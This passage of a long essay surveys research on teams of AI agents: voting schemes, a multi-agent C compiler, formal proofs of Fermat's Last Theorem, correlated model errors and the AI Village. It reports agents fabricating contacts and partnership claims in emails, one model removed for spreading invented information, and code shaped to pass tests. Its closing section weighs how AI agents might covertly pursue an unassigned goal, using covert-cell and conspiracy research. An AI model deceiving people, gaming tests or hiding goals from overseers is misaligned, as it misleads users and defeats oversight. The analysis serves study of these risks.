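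The experiment is impressive, but it depends on conditions that few projects meet. The researchers gave the agents the strategy because they wanted to test only how well models carry out a plan. They acknowledge that ten lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Each move also has one right answer, so a computer can count identical answers as votes. This would not work for writing a novel, because two good novelists would never write the same sentence. Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let agents vote on how to split up a problem, with promising first results on multiplying large numbers.

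Errors must also be nearly independent. Imagine a single move that fools the model 60 per cent of the time. With a lead of three, the right answer wins that vote about 23 per cent of the time, and with a lead of four only 16 per cent, so more voting makes the mistake more certain. When the researchers asked the model twice about the same 10,000 moves, no move came out wrong both times, which is a good sign. In the full run, though, more moves had two wrong answers at the start than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out the long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared mistakes. (Copies of one model may have blind spots in common on more varied work too.)

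### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026 Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Nobody could write out the steps for this job in advance. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

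The team had no manager, and the agents couldn't send each other messages. Whenever an agent's session ended, the harness started a new one with an empty context window. The agent read the notes in the project's files, chose the task that most obviously needed doing, and claimed it by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one of the files, and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everybody else's and deleted its claim.

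An organisation with this little structure relies heavily on its tests. Carlini spent most of his effort on them, and warned that unless the tests are nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem. He made them print only a few lines, so that they didn't fill the context window. Because agents couldn't tell the time and would run tests for hours, he added a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. Each agent got a different sample, so the team still covered everything. Towards the end, agents kept breaking old features when adding new ones, so he tightened the rules to block code that did this.

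While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to share because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of them, each agent worked on compiling a different small program, such as the database SQLite. Then the team stalled on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, which for a while made them no more useful than one agent.

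Carlini got the agents moving again with GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the rest. If it broke, the test gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the fault's location. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files, just as the clicks in Simon's example of the safe let a thief solve one dial at a time. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took another method.

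The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and compile the game Doom, but it had faults that Carlini tried hard to fix and couldn't. Its 16-bit code, which an ordinary PC needs to start booting, took up more than 60 kilobytes against a limit of 32, so the compiler passes that job to GCC. The assembler and linker, which do the last stages of the translation, were still buggy. Compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's do with all its optimisations switched off. New features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked.

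Chris Lattner, who has led the development of several widely used compilers, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he called it a competent textbook implementation, the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But he thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than at general solutions, as one would expect from agents that had little besides the tests to judge their work by.

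Carlini did not have a single agent try the same job on the same budget, so we can't tell from his project how much the team contributed. The choice of model did matter, since the previous one, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

Overwriting seems to be a common problem in such teams. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that when two agents change the same file, each tends to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. Its developers now send these conflicts to a third agent that has no stake in either version. Agents also record their design decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision must include a reference that the compiler checks. The software can then find every place that relied on an old decision, which guards against problems caused by outdated notes.

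### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians then wanted to formalise it, which means writing out every step, including those a human reader would skip, in a language that a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to do this since 2024, and people expected it to take years.

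In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. The proof is 13 million lines long, written in the language Lean, and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard explained in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that it follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, not the more modern route his own project had taken.

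The agents' early attempts failed. They made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by the Columbia University group that built the platform the agents later used. Individually, the agents were capable enough. The few dozen that failed ran in the same project as those that succeeded, and some of the failed attempts' work, about 7 per cent of the lines, ended up in the final proof.

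Prove2Me supplied the missing organisation with a graph that links every theorem to the smaller theorems its proof needs. Any agent can split a theorem into parts or look up which unproved parts are ready to work on, so no agent has to remember the whole plan. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so one agent can use a result while another is still proving it. It also describes every statement in ordinary language to help agents find results to reuse.

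Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't show whether an unproved statement is worth proving. A false statement in the plan could waste days of work. Agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before anyone started on a proof, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. They also checked each other's plans. On the third day, an agent dropped a planned proof after another pointed out a mistake in it. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a step another had marked as taking "days" depended on a theorem that the project rated at months.

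Agents were no better than people at predicting when they would finish, but they overestimated the time needed instead of underestimating it. On the fifth morning, their shared plan listed an estimate of one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening.

Researchers contributed little beyond the organisation. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other mathematics, and occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular part soon. However, the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, including Buzzard's.

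In November, Anthropic repeated the feat with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a deliberately simple organisation of one lead and 999 helpers. The instructions told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. All the agents shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. They submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where an automatic grader checked them.

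| | Published in September | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | about 6 billion tokens | about 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph of theorems | a lead agent and a shared database |
| Guidance during the run | occasional comments on priorities | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

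The November team did not use Prove2Me, but it started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones towards it), a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of the work, so the second run is better evidence of how fast agents can fill in a good outline than of whether a thousand agents can organise themselves. The second run also used a newer model than the first.

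No single agent could have finished in a comparable time. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours do at most 28,700 hours of work, or a little over three years for one agent. One agent with a good graph of the theorems might also have finished in that time, but nobody has tried.

### Teams against agents working separately

Famous results like these have no comparison group, but *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) included one. It gave the same task to a team of agents that could share their findings and to the same number of agents working alone, with equal resources for each agent, and compared the team's result with the best result from the agents working alone. The team had no roles and no leader. Its members wrote their findings, failures and scores into shared files, and were instructed to try different approaches and to adopt another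 agent's approach only when it was clearly better.

One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed fewer than 1 per cent of the games by itself. (Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on this test, and the researchers chose a weaker one to leave room for improvement.)

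| Agents | Games completed by the best of that many separate agents | Games completed by a team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The average comes from a few games. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games, but on those they did far better than separate agents. A single agent failed all 64 attempts at one of these games, while teams of five completed it 65 per cent of the time. A single agent with five times the usual allowance of moves cleared no level of that game in more than 10 per cent of its attempts, so extra moves alone were not enough. The teams used about twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching their results with more separate agents would have taken four to five times the teams' tokens.

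A team of agents that share results can finish sooner than any of them would alone. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours and two. Separately, each takes six hours. If they share results, both can start the second stage when A finishes the first, after one hour, and B completes the task two hours later. The team takes three hours because each stage lasts only as long as it takes whichever agent happens to be fastest.

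The gap between agents that share results and agents that work separately widens with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, each taking an agent one hour on average with a lot of random variation, and the deadline is five hours. Under the model that Park and colleagues use to explain their results, five separate agents have about a 15 per cent chance that at least one finishes, while a team of five that shares every result has a chance above 99 per cent. If the five copy each other so closely that they explore only as much as two agents would, the team's chance falls to about 54 per cent. The model assumes that sharing uses no time or other resources, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration.

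In their longest experiment, four agents worked together for 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. The smallest version people had made was 2,461 bytes. The best of four separate agents reached 3,160 bytes and the team reached 1,957. The team was behind during the first hour, probably because its agents spent time sharing before they had much to share.

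The log of this run shows the agents building on each other's work. One agent found a compact design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and began improving different parts. Later, the first agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was already 1,970. A lone agent might have discarded it, but this one combined it with a teammate's component and got 1,959 bytes. The teammate then saved the last two bytes by rearranging some numbers. The volunteers in Ought's relay mostly couldn't build on each other's work like this, perhaps because they had only ten minutes to understand the project, while each agent had days and a score that showed at once whether a change had helped.

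Without such a score, the advantage disappeared. On 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, pairs of communicating agents succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time. The official test runs only after the agents have finished, so they often couldn't tell which partial solution was worth copying. The comparison slightly favours the separate agents, because a user with two different answers and no grader would have to guess which one was right.

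Communication also didn't help when five agents had to share the number of moves that one agent normally gets. They did worse than the single agent because each had too few moves to discover anything worth sharing.

### Recognising the right answer

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, studied what a team can do when nobody knows in advance how to split the problem. They formed a team of three different models, one of which read records of the team's earlier discussions and proposed better ways to organise them. In one such strategy, each model suggests a method that differs from those already proposed, and the team then compares the results and repairs the mistakes. For mathematics, the researchers developed the strategies on only 15 problems, then used them unchanged on new ones. They did the same for questions of knowledge and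 logic with a second team of three other models.

| Average correct answers | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| One model playing every role, with about the same computing | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| A perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| The team | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| The team, if it always picked its best candidate answer | 75.2% | 87.9% |

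In mathematics and physics, the team scored higher than it would have by always picking the best of its members' separate answers, so it must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. On one competition problem, all three agents began with wrong answers. One had the right method but had miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the correction.

On knowledge and logic problems, the team barely beat a single model that played all the roles. The team had a correct answer among its candidates 87.9 per cent of the time, more than enough to win, but it often chose a wrong one. The researchers therefore measured how easy it is to recognise a correct solution in each of eight sets of problems, by showing ten other models a right and a wrong solution side by side and counting how often they chose the right one. The team generally improved most on its strongest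 member in the sets where this was easiest. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical.

Eight sets of problems is a small sample, and the sets also differ in other ways, such as how much room they left for improvement. The problems are short, and Pappu and colleagues used older models because newer ones would have solved too many of them. But the explanation agrees with Park's result on very different tasks. It probably matters more in a long project, because someone must repeatedly decide which of several partial results to build on. Ought's judges had the same difficulty choosing between a true claim about a film and a false one.

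A team can also agree too early. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of groupthink, from research on human organisations, to AI agents. They noticed that agents working on a hard mathematical problem tend to settle on one line of reasoning and stay there. On 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set drawn from current research, independent agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35 per cent and a team of four solved 57 per cent. An organisation that first made the agents explore alternatives, and then had a team check each promising answer, solved 78 per cent.

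These percentages stand for eight, 13 and 18 problems solved, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the improvement from eight to 18 is large, and the same model did all the work. The agents look for ideas separately, then test them together. Park's team used a milder form of this separation, asking agents to keep one difference of their own even after adopting another agent's approach.

### How many agents, and how much talk

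Teams are most useful when agents can check partial results as they go, each have enough resources to explore, and keep trying different things. For example, an agent stuck in the middle of a proof benefits when another agent proves the next lemma, but 16 agents fixing the same bug don't help one another. Park and colleagues point out that earlier studies found the largest gains from teams on tasks that split neatly into parts, and that those gains shrank as the underlying model got better at the task. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of when AI agents should communicate, cites research in which a single agent with the same budget often matched or beat a team.

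More communication between agents doesn't seem to help by itself. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested letting teams of coding agents message each other. The two stronger models' teams scored about the same as before, and the weakest model's teams lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports from workers to a lead agent, which would receive the results anyway. Workers sent each other less than one message per task, even when instructed to collaborate.

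Agents working together can also fail to share their most useful findings. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), agents ran tests together to find a hidden explanation. Letting them talk freely sometimes made the search worse, because they often didn't report the tests that had ruled something out, and several of them ran overlapping tests. The neighbour who takes over a half-restored boat could likewise try a glue that has already failed, if the owner's notes don't mention it.

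Team size also affects results, and the best size varies by task. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) tested agents on twelve research tasks, with up to 12 hours for each. Bigger teams did better up to a point, beyond which adding another team helped more than enlarging the existing one. On one task, a single team of 100 agents scored far below smaller teams totaling 100 agents. On another, two teams of 50 got perfect scores, while twenty teams of five did no better than agents working separately. Lattimer and colleagues found gaps of up to 13 points between ten agents working as one group and the same ten split into separate teams, and the better arrangement depended on the task. Developers mostly can't predict the best size yet, so they try several.

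## Where do AI agents differ from the people in an organisation?

When a hospital wants a second opinion, it asks another doctor, who probably trained elsewhere and has seen different patients. A developer usually starts another copy of the same model, or at best a model from a different company, and this check is much less useful if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things.

### Shared mistakes

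Correlated errors are mistakes that several workers tend to make together, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for them in the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement is natural because certain wrong options are more tempting, and people would probably choose those too. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies.

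Newer models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The judges were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent judges:

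n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is their average correlation, and n_eff is the number of independent judges who would supply as much evidence. Three strong judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built on smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, count as about 3.5. The formula doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, but in this case voting also improved accuracy only slightly. The majority of the three strong judges was right 93.3 per cent of the time, against an average of 92 per cent for one judge.

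Adding more voters doesn't remove this limit. Suppose each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and in half of all cases something they have in common makes them all give the same verdict, right or wrong. Under the model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the vote will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, even with a million voters. A majority vote can also do worse than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model got the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

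People's errors are also correlated, but they appear to be less so than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o, and the human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

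A better comparison gives people and agents the same task. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

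Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, since the worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on only 419. Those 419 failures probably occurred where members of the group shared the same fault, which voting can't fix.

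Agents also struggle to check one another's long pieces of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the point where an agent's run went wrong. On software tasks, two of them found the exact point less than 20 per cent of the time. The longest runs, which most need a reviewer in a long project, were the hardest to diagnose.

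### The AI Village

Since April 2025, agents from several companies have worked side by side on open-ended goals in a project called the AI Village. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer. The project now has 27 agents, which run eight hours a day. Each has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, and examples include opening a merchandise shop and reducing global poverty.

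Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' review of the project's first nine months, covers 16 goals and 19 models. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity with help from human viewers in the chat. They also brought 23 people to an event in a park and recruited 39 people for an experiment that had no control condition.

While the agents were planning the event, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. The mistake spread because the other agents deferred to o3, so models with quite different training could have made it too. Human committees also believe things that nobody has checked, but agents seem especially ready to agree with a confident colleague.

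The memory files caused a less obvious problem. After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember, and when the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. Kozobarich found that conclusions are more likely than doubts to be kept. A note that the agent has checked a document thoroughly stays in the file after the reasons for doubt have been dropped, so in the next session the agent treats the matter as settled.

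The rewriting sometimes changes a note's meaning. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a social network were mostly talking to themselves, and noted which threads to avoid. A rewrite turned this note into a warning that those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

The Village is not a controlled experiment. It has had only one copy of most models, so nobody can tell whether a second copy would have made the same mistakes. By late 2025, newer models invented fewer facts and stayed on task longer, though Tekofsky adds that they often became less effective once they had finished the most obvious jobs.

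### Learning on the job

Someone who has worked for a firm for five years knows which customers pay late and which machine is unreliable. Much of this tacit knowledge builds up without anyone deciding to record it. An agent keeps only what it or its software puts into notes. It is no more skilled on its two-hundredth invoice than on its first unless someone wrote down the lessons and the agent reads them.

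An agent can also learn the wrong lesson. In the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded several software faults in its memory file, which led it to expect more, and it then mistook its own misclicks for faults. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale. A human colleague might have watched it work and pointed out that it was pressing the wrong button.

This difference hinders agents most on long projects, where people gain the most from experience. But agents also don't lose skills through lack of practice. Lockheed's factory lost experience when production slowed, while a model left unused for a year works as well afterwards as before. When the developer withdraws the model, though, every copy becomes unavailable at once, and a new model has to continue the work from the notes.

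### Nothing to lose

Organisations use pay to keep people at dull work, and the threat of losing pay or reputation to keep them honest. Agents don't need a monthly reward to keep doing tedious jobs, such as inspecting drains all year, so one of the main causes of human procrastination doesn't apply to them.

The second is harder to replace. During two of the Village's goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. Most of the addresses didn't exist, so only dozens arrived. An employee who did this would risk dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, but an agent loses nothing. The organisers eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information, but that could deter the other agents only if their notes or training reflected it.

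Penalties might not have helped much, because most of these falsehoods seem not to have been deliberate. When the organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. They now require agents to get human approval before contacting strangers. This makes the people who run the agents responsible, and they can check only as much as they have time to read.

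### Work without a score

Models learn a great deal from tasks a computer can mark, and METR found them weaker where success is a matter of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, describes how this could get worse. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

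In *Viva La Vida* (2026), agents searched for proofs of open mathematical problems, where nothing outside the system could confirm a success. Other models checked each proof, which passed only if every checker approved it. A checker that failed to run counted as a refusal. The checkers' mistaken verdicts then went into the memory that guided later attempts, so the system's own errors misdirected its later work.

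Real-world results don't always help agents judge their methods either. When the Village repeated its charity fundraiser in 2026, more capable agents raised only $510, a quarter of the first total. The organisers blame the loss of a human audience, because people could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. An agent that judged its methods by the money raised would have concluded that they had got worse.

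People also get little feedback on open-ended work, and planners have been over-optimistic about big projects for decades. The lack of feedback hinders agents more because they depend heavily on checking their work as they go.

### Copies, patience and paperwork

A developer with a good agent can start a thousand copies of it in minutes, whereas a firm can't copy an excellent engineer. Each copy has all the general skills of the original, so the training of newcomers that Brooks described is reduced to explaining the project. Ron and colleagues could collect 69 attempts at their program without recruiting any students. The copies also share the same blind spots, so copying helps more with doing work than with checking it.

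Agents are cheap and don't get tired. AI Village puts its running costs at about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents, or at most about $8 an hour for each agent. But an agent that never gets bored may not notice that its work is pointless. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments.

Agents are also willing to document everything, unlike most people. This ought to be their greatest advantage in a long project, since Murray would have saved years if Furnivall's volunteers had kept such records. In the Village, however, agents wrote guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and listed lessons that they later had to learn again. Kozobarich compares this with *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated world that could leave written objects behind. The objects did little to make knowledge more stable unless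 later agents read and reworked them. Documentation therefore helps only if something makes the agents read it.

### Does longer work divide more easily?

Even if agents can't build up experience over years, they can finish a long project that consists of many shorter jobs. Cotra argued in March 2026 that most long projects are like this.

She compares tasks of different lengths. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and several people can't share it, because each step depends on the exact result of the last. A simple browser game takes a day, and its parts affect one another, so one person working alone will probably finish it fastest. A month's work is easier to divide. One person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds the screen for managing stock, and they may benefit from writing down how the parts fit together. Projects that take years of work almost always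 have separate milestones and teams.

If this pattern held completely, agents that could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would spend their two weeks dividing up the current goal, and others would complete the pieces. With good enough records, no agent would need to understand the whole project.

Cotra thinks dividing a long project into tasks for AI agents probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from a shared sense of the bigger picture that task lists don't capture. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out.

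Cotra's guess of two months for the split is about 350 working hours, more than four times what an 80-hour agent can manage. If splitting a project always took a third of its length, such an agent could split only projects of up to 240 hours, or six weeks. If it took 5 per cent, the limit would be 1,600 hours, or about nine months. Nobody has measured this share. Cotra still expects the method to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents can do far more planning and record-keeping than people would put up with.

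Her argument also affects how to measure agents. METR already tries to leave out long tasks that many people could share, and her colleague Tom Cunningham suggests going further by rating tasks by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. The two measures have been similar for METR's tasks so far, but if they differ on longer tasks, time horizons could rise sharply without agents getting much better at work that can't be divided among people.

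### Work that stays in one head

Length itself matters more in AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which grades systems by how long people would need to match them. A "t-AGI" is an artificial general intelligence that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI could write a short article. A one-month AGI could supervise a large project or become proficient in a new field, and a one-year AGI could do practically everything.

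Ngo thinks coherence over time is a very hard problem, and notes that people still struggle with it although evolution presumably favoured it strongly. He adds that the longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on, and that training on long tasks costs more. He expected that at the end of 2025 the best people would still be better than AI at pursuing a plan over several days. They probably were, since the longest time horizon measured for a model was then about five hours.

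But Ngo also thinks that people can almost always split projects longer than a year into parts that don't require an overview of the whole. So he and Cotra disagree mainly about how long a project must be before it can be divided. A year is about 2,000 working hours, 25 times Cotra's figure of 80.

Some projects may be hard to divide, however long they are. Cotra gives a possible exception, a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture before a breakthrough. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone, and much of the difficulty was working out what the parts of the proof should be. Ngo uses the theorem as an example of a project that can be divided. The finished proof can be, but nobody could have assigned the parts before Wiles knew what they were.

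A commenter on Ngo's essay gives a less famous case. He had helped design a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had developed his own concepts for how its features affected one another. If someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences and some possible remedies. He doubted that language models would ever do such work without new algorithms. Ngo replied that his framework already allows for this, since a month of research needs a one-month AGI.

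### What recent results imply

Results since then support Cotra's view more than the commenter's. Agents that could only handle tasks that take a person hours when working alone have together built a compiler and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in the first Fermat run they did much of the work of dividing the project into tasks themselves. Park's four agents also learned a lot about an unusual problem while shrinking one tiny program.

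The compiler had tests, the tiny program had a score, and the formal proof had a published argument to follow, whereas Wiles and the lidar designer had no such guide. These projects show that agents can divide and complete very long work when they can check the parts, but they are weaker evidence about work where the main difficulty is finding the parts.

By METR's figures, the 80-hour condition might hold in roughly six months, if the longest public time horizon, now 27 hours, keeps doubling every 3.6 months. But a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and Cotra's argument depends on agents that do such tasks consistently. With METR's curve and b = 1, a model that succeeds on 80 per cent of 80-hour tasks has a horizon of 320 hours, which would be about 13 months away. Reaching Ngo's year at the 50 per cent level would take about 22 months. These projections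 assume a steady trend and apply mainly to software.

There is less evidence that dividing the work helps with open-ended goals. The Village's organisers reran a few of these goals with a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole village.

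## Could a group of AI agents pursue a goal that nobody gave it?

People chose the goal of every large project that teams of AI agents have finished. Carlini wanted a compiler, and Anthropic's researchers wanted a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They also paid for the computing and provided tests or a proof checker that rejected bad work. Long human projects usually have a sponsor too. Oxford University Press paid for Murray's dictionary, and Lawes left money for his wheat field.

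Recent results suggest that AI agents of limited coherence can often reach a long-horizon goal that people have set and support, when a computer can check the parts of the work. This is weak evidence that they could reach a goal that nobody assigned and that people would stop them from pursuing if they noticed. Most of what makes up for limited coherence comes from the people who set and support the goal.

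Suppose five employees of a city's water department decide to dig a tunnel the city hasn't approved. They can't put it in the budget, advertise for diggers or ask an inspector whether the roof is safe. The pay and audits that keep them at their ordinary work pull them away from the tunnel. They may forget the route unless they write it down, but then somebody may find the paper.

An AI agent could end up with a goal nobody gave it through goal drift, or because training left it with an aim that shows only in certain situations. It could also keep its assigned goal but pursue it in a way its user would have rejected.

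### What secrecy costs a group

Members of a covert group have to communicate to get anything done, but each message can give them away. *Strong by concealment* (Jaspers, 2019) reviews research on how criminal groups handle this trade-off. Groups that put efficiency first tend to be centralised, while those that put secrecy first tend to split into small cells whose members know each other but not the rest of the network.

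In a group of 40 people who all know each other, one informer can name the other 39. If they form eight cells of five, and only one member of each cell knows anyone outside it, most informers can name only four. The same split saves time in a software company, where teams can still ask each other for help, but a cell that lacks a skill has to do without it. Terrorist groups can accept this more easily than gangs that trade every day, because they act less often and so need to talk less.

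Leaders of covert groups also lose control. They can't easily tell whether a distant cell is following the plan or wasting the money, so they usually ask for reports and receipts. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines how such monitoring creates weaknesses that governments can exploit. In 2007, for example, American troops captured files that al-Qaeda in Iraq had kept on hundreds of its foreign recruits.

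*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) presents a mathematical model of the same problem. Members who share more information cooperate more easily but are more exposed to the police. Whether a hierarchy or a set of cells works best depends partly on how the police look for criminals.

Recruiting is also slow for criminals, who mostly work with relatives and friends because they need people they can trust. They take a risk whenever they need a stranger's skills. The Stanford researchers' software could hire strangers within minutes because its work didn't need to be secret.

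Business cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, seem to escape part of the trade-off. Jaspers studied 14 cartels that the Dutch competition authority had fined between 2007 and 2012, and found that their members communicated often and at length. He attributes their survival to the legitimate business around them, not to isolation. The finding about communication is partly a result of how he chose his cases, since he picked ones with plenty of documents, which would exclude a cartel that wrote nothing down. But it makes sense that members of a cartel can hide more easily when they already have offices, salaries and ordinary reasons to meet. An AI agent with a goal that nobody gave it might likewise use the computers and shared files of a project that somebody else was paying for.

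### How long people keep secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a conspiracy can last. He assumed that each conspirator has the same small chance p of revealing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak ends the conspiracy. For N conspirators, the chance of exposure within t years is then

1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

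where 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three real cases, by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent when each one came out.

| Case | People who might have leaked | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an American programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
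| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest of these estimates to work out how many people can keep a secret with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. His highest estimate gives a very different answer.

| Years | Most people, with the lowest p | Most people, with the highest p |
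|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2,500 | 42 |
| 10 | about 1,260 | 21 |
| 30 | 418 | 7 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon fail. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, objects that all three of Grimes's cases came to light. Nobody can count the conspiracies that never did, so the estimates of p may be too high.

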